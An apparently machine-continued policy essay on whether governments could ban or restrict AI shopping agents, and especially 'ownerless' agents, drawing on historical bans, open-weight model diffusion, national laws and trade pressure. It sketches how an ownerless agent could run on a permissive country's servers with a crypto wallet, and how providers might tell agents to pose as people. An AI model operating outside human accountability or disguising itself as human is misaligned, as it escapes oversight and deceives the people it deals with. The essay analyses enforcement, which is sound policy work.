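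Not every valuable technology spreads. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. A ban on autonomous agents would require something similar of shopkeepers, since no single shop would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.

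AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles that reflect sunlight. In a challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine sooner.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, far more than gamblers or bitcoin miners stand to gain. Spread across ten billion people, that would be about $100 to $1,000 per person a year. But nobody can buy a cooler climate just for themselves, whereas a shopper who uses an agent gets the whole benefit immediately.

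Most of the benefit of challenge trials also goes to the public, and the trials need hospitals, doctors and an ethics committee, any of which can refuse. People do pay for electricity themselves, but they can get it without nuclear power, so Barnett and colleagues think nuclear power is weak evidence about AI. None of the three cases therefore involves demand much like that for shopping agents. They may be a better guide to ownerless agents, which few people want for their own use.

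Barnett and colleagues list restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but couldn't stop Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a weapon, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. Encryption is probably the closest of these to AI agents, because anyone can copy software.

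They also count nuclear weapons as a failure of control, since many countries built them. This seems too harsh, because only nine of the world's nearly 200 countries have them eight decades after the first test. The materials are hard to make, the factories are hard to hide, and most governments have agreed not to acquire the weapons.

These cases are a small and lopsided sample. AI Impacts looked for examples of restraint, while Barnett and colleagues looked for examples of its failure. The bans on alcohol, gambling and mining are well known partly because people defied them. Their effects are also hard to compare, because the mining figure is a share of world computing power, the alcohol figure is an estimate from hospital and police records, and the gambling figure comes from a survey of young people. These cases don't show how often bans succeed, but they suggest that a ban is more likely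 to succeed when there are few suppliers, the equipment is easy to see, lawful substitutes exist, the public supports the ban and states agree.

### When anyone can download the supplier's product

A ban is easier to enforce against a few companies than against thousands of bootleggers, and only a few companies make the strongest AI models. But in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models only about four months behind the best models overall. If governments stopped the leading companies from offering agents in January, people could download a model roughly as capable as January's best by about May, as long as somebody kept releasing open-weight models.

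The gap might widen under a ban if developers of open-weight models could no longer learn from the outputs of leading ones. The current gap is also an average across tests of ability, and a model four months behind on those tests could be further behind at running a shop. Still, a four-month delay is a weak basis for keeping agents out of the economy.

Once somebody has downloaded a model, its developer can't close their account, read their requests or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. A law that makes developers monitor their customers therefore does nothing about these copies.

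Other companies can still refuse the agent. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips, so most people would have to rent a server. The server company can require the customer's name and shut the machine down, although it may not be able to tell what the machine is doing. Somebody with a smaller model and a good computer at home doesn't need to rent one. Whichever model it uses, the agent still has to find a shop that will sell to it and a way to pay.

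Banning new open-weight releases wouldn't recall the old ones, but it could limit how capable freely available models become. If the last release came in 2027, an ownerless agent in 2030 would have to rely on a 2027 model and whatever improvements hobbyists had managed to make. This matters for people like Cohen, who worry about agents much more capable than today's. Each release before the ban makes it less useful, because it permanently raises the capability of the models anyone can run.

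One country couldn't enforce a ban alone. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the best-known open-weight models, and an American law wouldn't bind them in China.

### Equipment, substitutes and public support

Mining should be fairly easy to detect because it needs specialised machines and a great deal of electricity. Yet it continues in China, which bans it and closely supervises its power companies. If the machines there use 20 joules per trillion calculations, which is typical of fairly modern ones, Philpot's estimate implies that they draw about 2.3 gigawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce.

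An AI agent is far easier to hide than a bitcoin mine. A single agent can run on part of a server, and that server looks the same as one running a lawful chatbot. Philpot reports that mining companies are even converting their sites to AI. An inspector who found a bitcoin machine in China in 2021 could be fairly sure that somebody was breaking the law, but would have learned almost nothing from finding an AI chip. A very large group of agents would use more power, which might make it detectable.

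Lawful substitutes can draw people away from a forbidden service. Many American states now allow sports betting, and the share of bets placed with illegal bookmakers fell from 40% in 2022 to about a third, according to an industry lobby's estimates in Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows*. But the amount bet illegally meanwhile rose by roughly $20 billion, to $84 billion, so legal betting seems to have attracted mostly new money.

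The obvious substitute for a user-directed agent is one that asks the shopper to approve each purchase, and the obvious substitute for an ownerless agent is one with an owner. Delegated agents are harder to replace because their owners want to avoid making every decision. Drago's example of renewable energy suggests that governments can also pay for better substitutes before the market would. As with betting, though, a fall in the illegal share isn't enough if the concern is the few illegal agents that remain.

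Public support probably matters because officials can't watch everybody. People may resent a rule that seems arbitrary. The director of the gambling survey said young people must be confused by laws that let them bet on a horse race but not on a card game. A rule that let Amazon's agent buy from other shops but kept Meta's out of Amazon would invite the same complaint. A ban on ownerless agents would probably be easier to defend, since it would take little away from ordinary users. People with no stake in such agents might also be willing to report them.

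### What five governments do about agents

The United States, the European Union, China, the United Kingdom and Singapore do not seem to bar AI agents from commerce outright. They mostly apply older laws and hold a person or company responsible.

In the United States, contract law already lets software make binding purchases. Congress hasn't passed the bills that would pause advanced AI or require agents to be registered, and the state laws that deny AI legal personhood don't stop it from buying things on someone's behalf. In practice, the most important restrictions on agents are the ones that shops and banks set.

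**United Kingdom.** The four regulators in the DRCF agree that existing law covers agents, and that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the company using it. A single shopping assistant could concern all four, for example over its handling of personal data, its security and its treatment of consumers. The data protection regulator requires traceable logs and meaningful human involvement. The competition regulator can also impose rules on the largest technology companies when they shut out rivals, so a British platform that refused competitors' agents might one day have to justify the refusal. The paper discusses possible futures and doesn't set policy.

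The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring, but it doesn't ban agents from buying things without approval. The think tank CEPS criticises European digital identity rules for assuming that only people and organisations take part online. An ownerless agent therefore couldn't get a European digital identity in its own name. That would keep it out only of services that ask for one, and even there it could present somebody else's.

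China's E-Commerce Law of 2018 makes a contract concluded by an automated system binding on whoever uses the system. Companies that offer generative AI to the public may also have to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms, which gives the state some say over which agents reach consumers. The 2021 crackdown also outlawed trading in cryptocurrency, which ownerless agents would probably depend on. This may be the nearest thing China has to a ban on such agents, though it may be unintended.

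Under Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed what an automated system did. In January 2026 the government published a voluntary framework for companies that use agents, which recommends limiting what an agent can do and assigning clear human responsibility.

These approaches are similar enough that governments could probably agree to require a responsible person for every agent. They would find it harder to agree on which agents to forbid, because none of the five has yet forbidden any class of agent at home.

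No treaty seems to forbid agents from trading or to require countries to register them. The 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracts, which Singapore has joined, makes automated trade easier by protecting contracts that no person reviewed. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no special rules for software that buys things. Existing joint standards, such as Web Bot Auth, are technical and optional.

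Military and economic competition is an obstacle to holding back advanced AI, and an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog notes that people often dismiss the idea because they expect competition to defeat it. But competing governments already cooperate against money laundering, even though some of them could profit from hosting it.

### How a permissive country could serve as a base

Suppose a small country lets anyone host agents without saying who owns them. Somebody uses an open-weight model to set up an agent on a server there, gives it a crypto wallet, and then stops managing it. The agent sells translations to American customers through a website. It pays the server company in tokens, and the server company sells the tokens at a local exchange to pay its electricity bill. No American law applies directly to the agent, the server company or the exchange.

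American law does apply to many of the companies they deal with. Customers may want to pay by card, and the card networks are American. If the agent takes stablecoins, the issuer may be able to freeze them. The exchange needs a bank, and that bank probably needs a larger foreign bank to handle its dollars. The United States can bar its own banks from dealing with foreign banks that serve unidentified agents, and it can limit chip sales to the country. It can also seize a website's address if an American company runs the registry, as prosecutors did with the poker sites.

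Whether this persuades the small country depends on what it stands to lose. If hosting agents earned it $50 million a year and its banks' access to dollars were worth $2 billion, it would do better to give up the agents if it saw more than a 2.5% chance of losing that access. These numbers are invented, but a gap this large is plausible for a small country. Similar pressure seems to have worked on the offshore centres that Findley and colleagues tested.

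The threat is much weaker against a large country. When China banned mining, more of the industry moved to the United States than anywhere else, and China could hardly close the American economy to stop the mining there. If the United States banned ownerless agents and China allowed them, those agents could use Chinese servers, shops and payment companies. Tariffs or limits on chips might still hurt, but each government would have to consider how the other would retaliate. An agreement between the largest economies would therefore probably matter more than a treaty with many small members.

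Governments can also make foreign companies follow local rules before selling there. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU. A government could go further and accept a foreign agent's credential only if the country that issued it requires a responsible person, verifies that person's identity and withdraws credentials after serious abuse. A shop in Berlin could then refuse an agent registered in a country that doesn't meet these conditions.

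The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that an international ban can work. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so a country couldn't profit much by staying out. Every country eventually joined. But the chemicals came from a fairly small number of factories, and industry developed substitutes. Some smuggling continued, but smuggled chemicals can't copy themselves as an AI agent could.

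Conditional access would probably work best on user-directed and delegated agents whose providers want millions of customers. A provider with shareholders and a large American business, like PartyGaming, has good reason to obey even before anyone threatens it. A provider with little to lose might behave like the poker companies that stayed in the American market, and disguise its payments or tell its agents to pose as people.

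An ownerless agent might not need access to the larger market. It might cover its costs by selling to customers in the permissive country or to other agents that pay in tokens. A foreign government could then stop it only by persuading the host country to act or by finding the server and cutting off something the server company needs.
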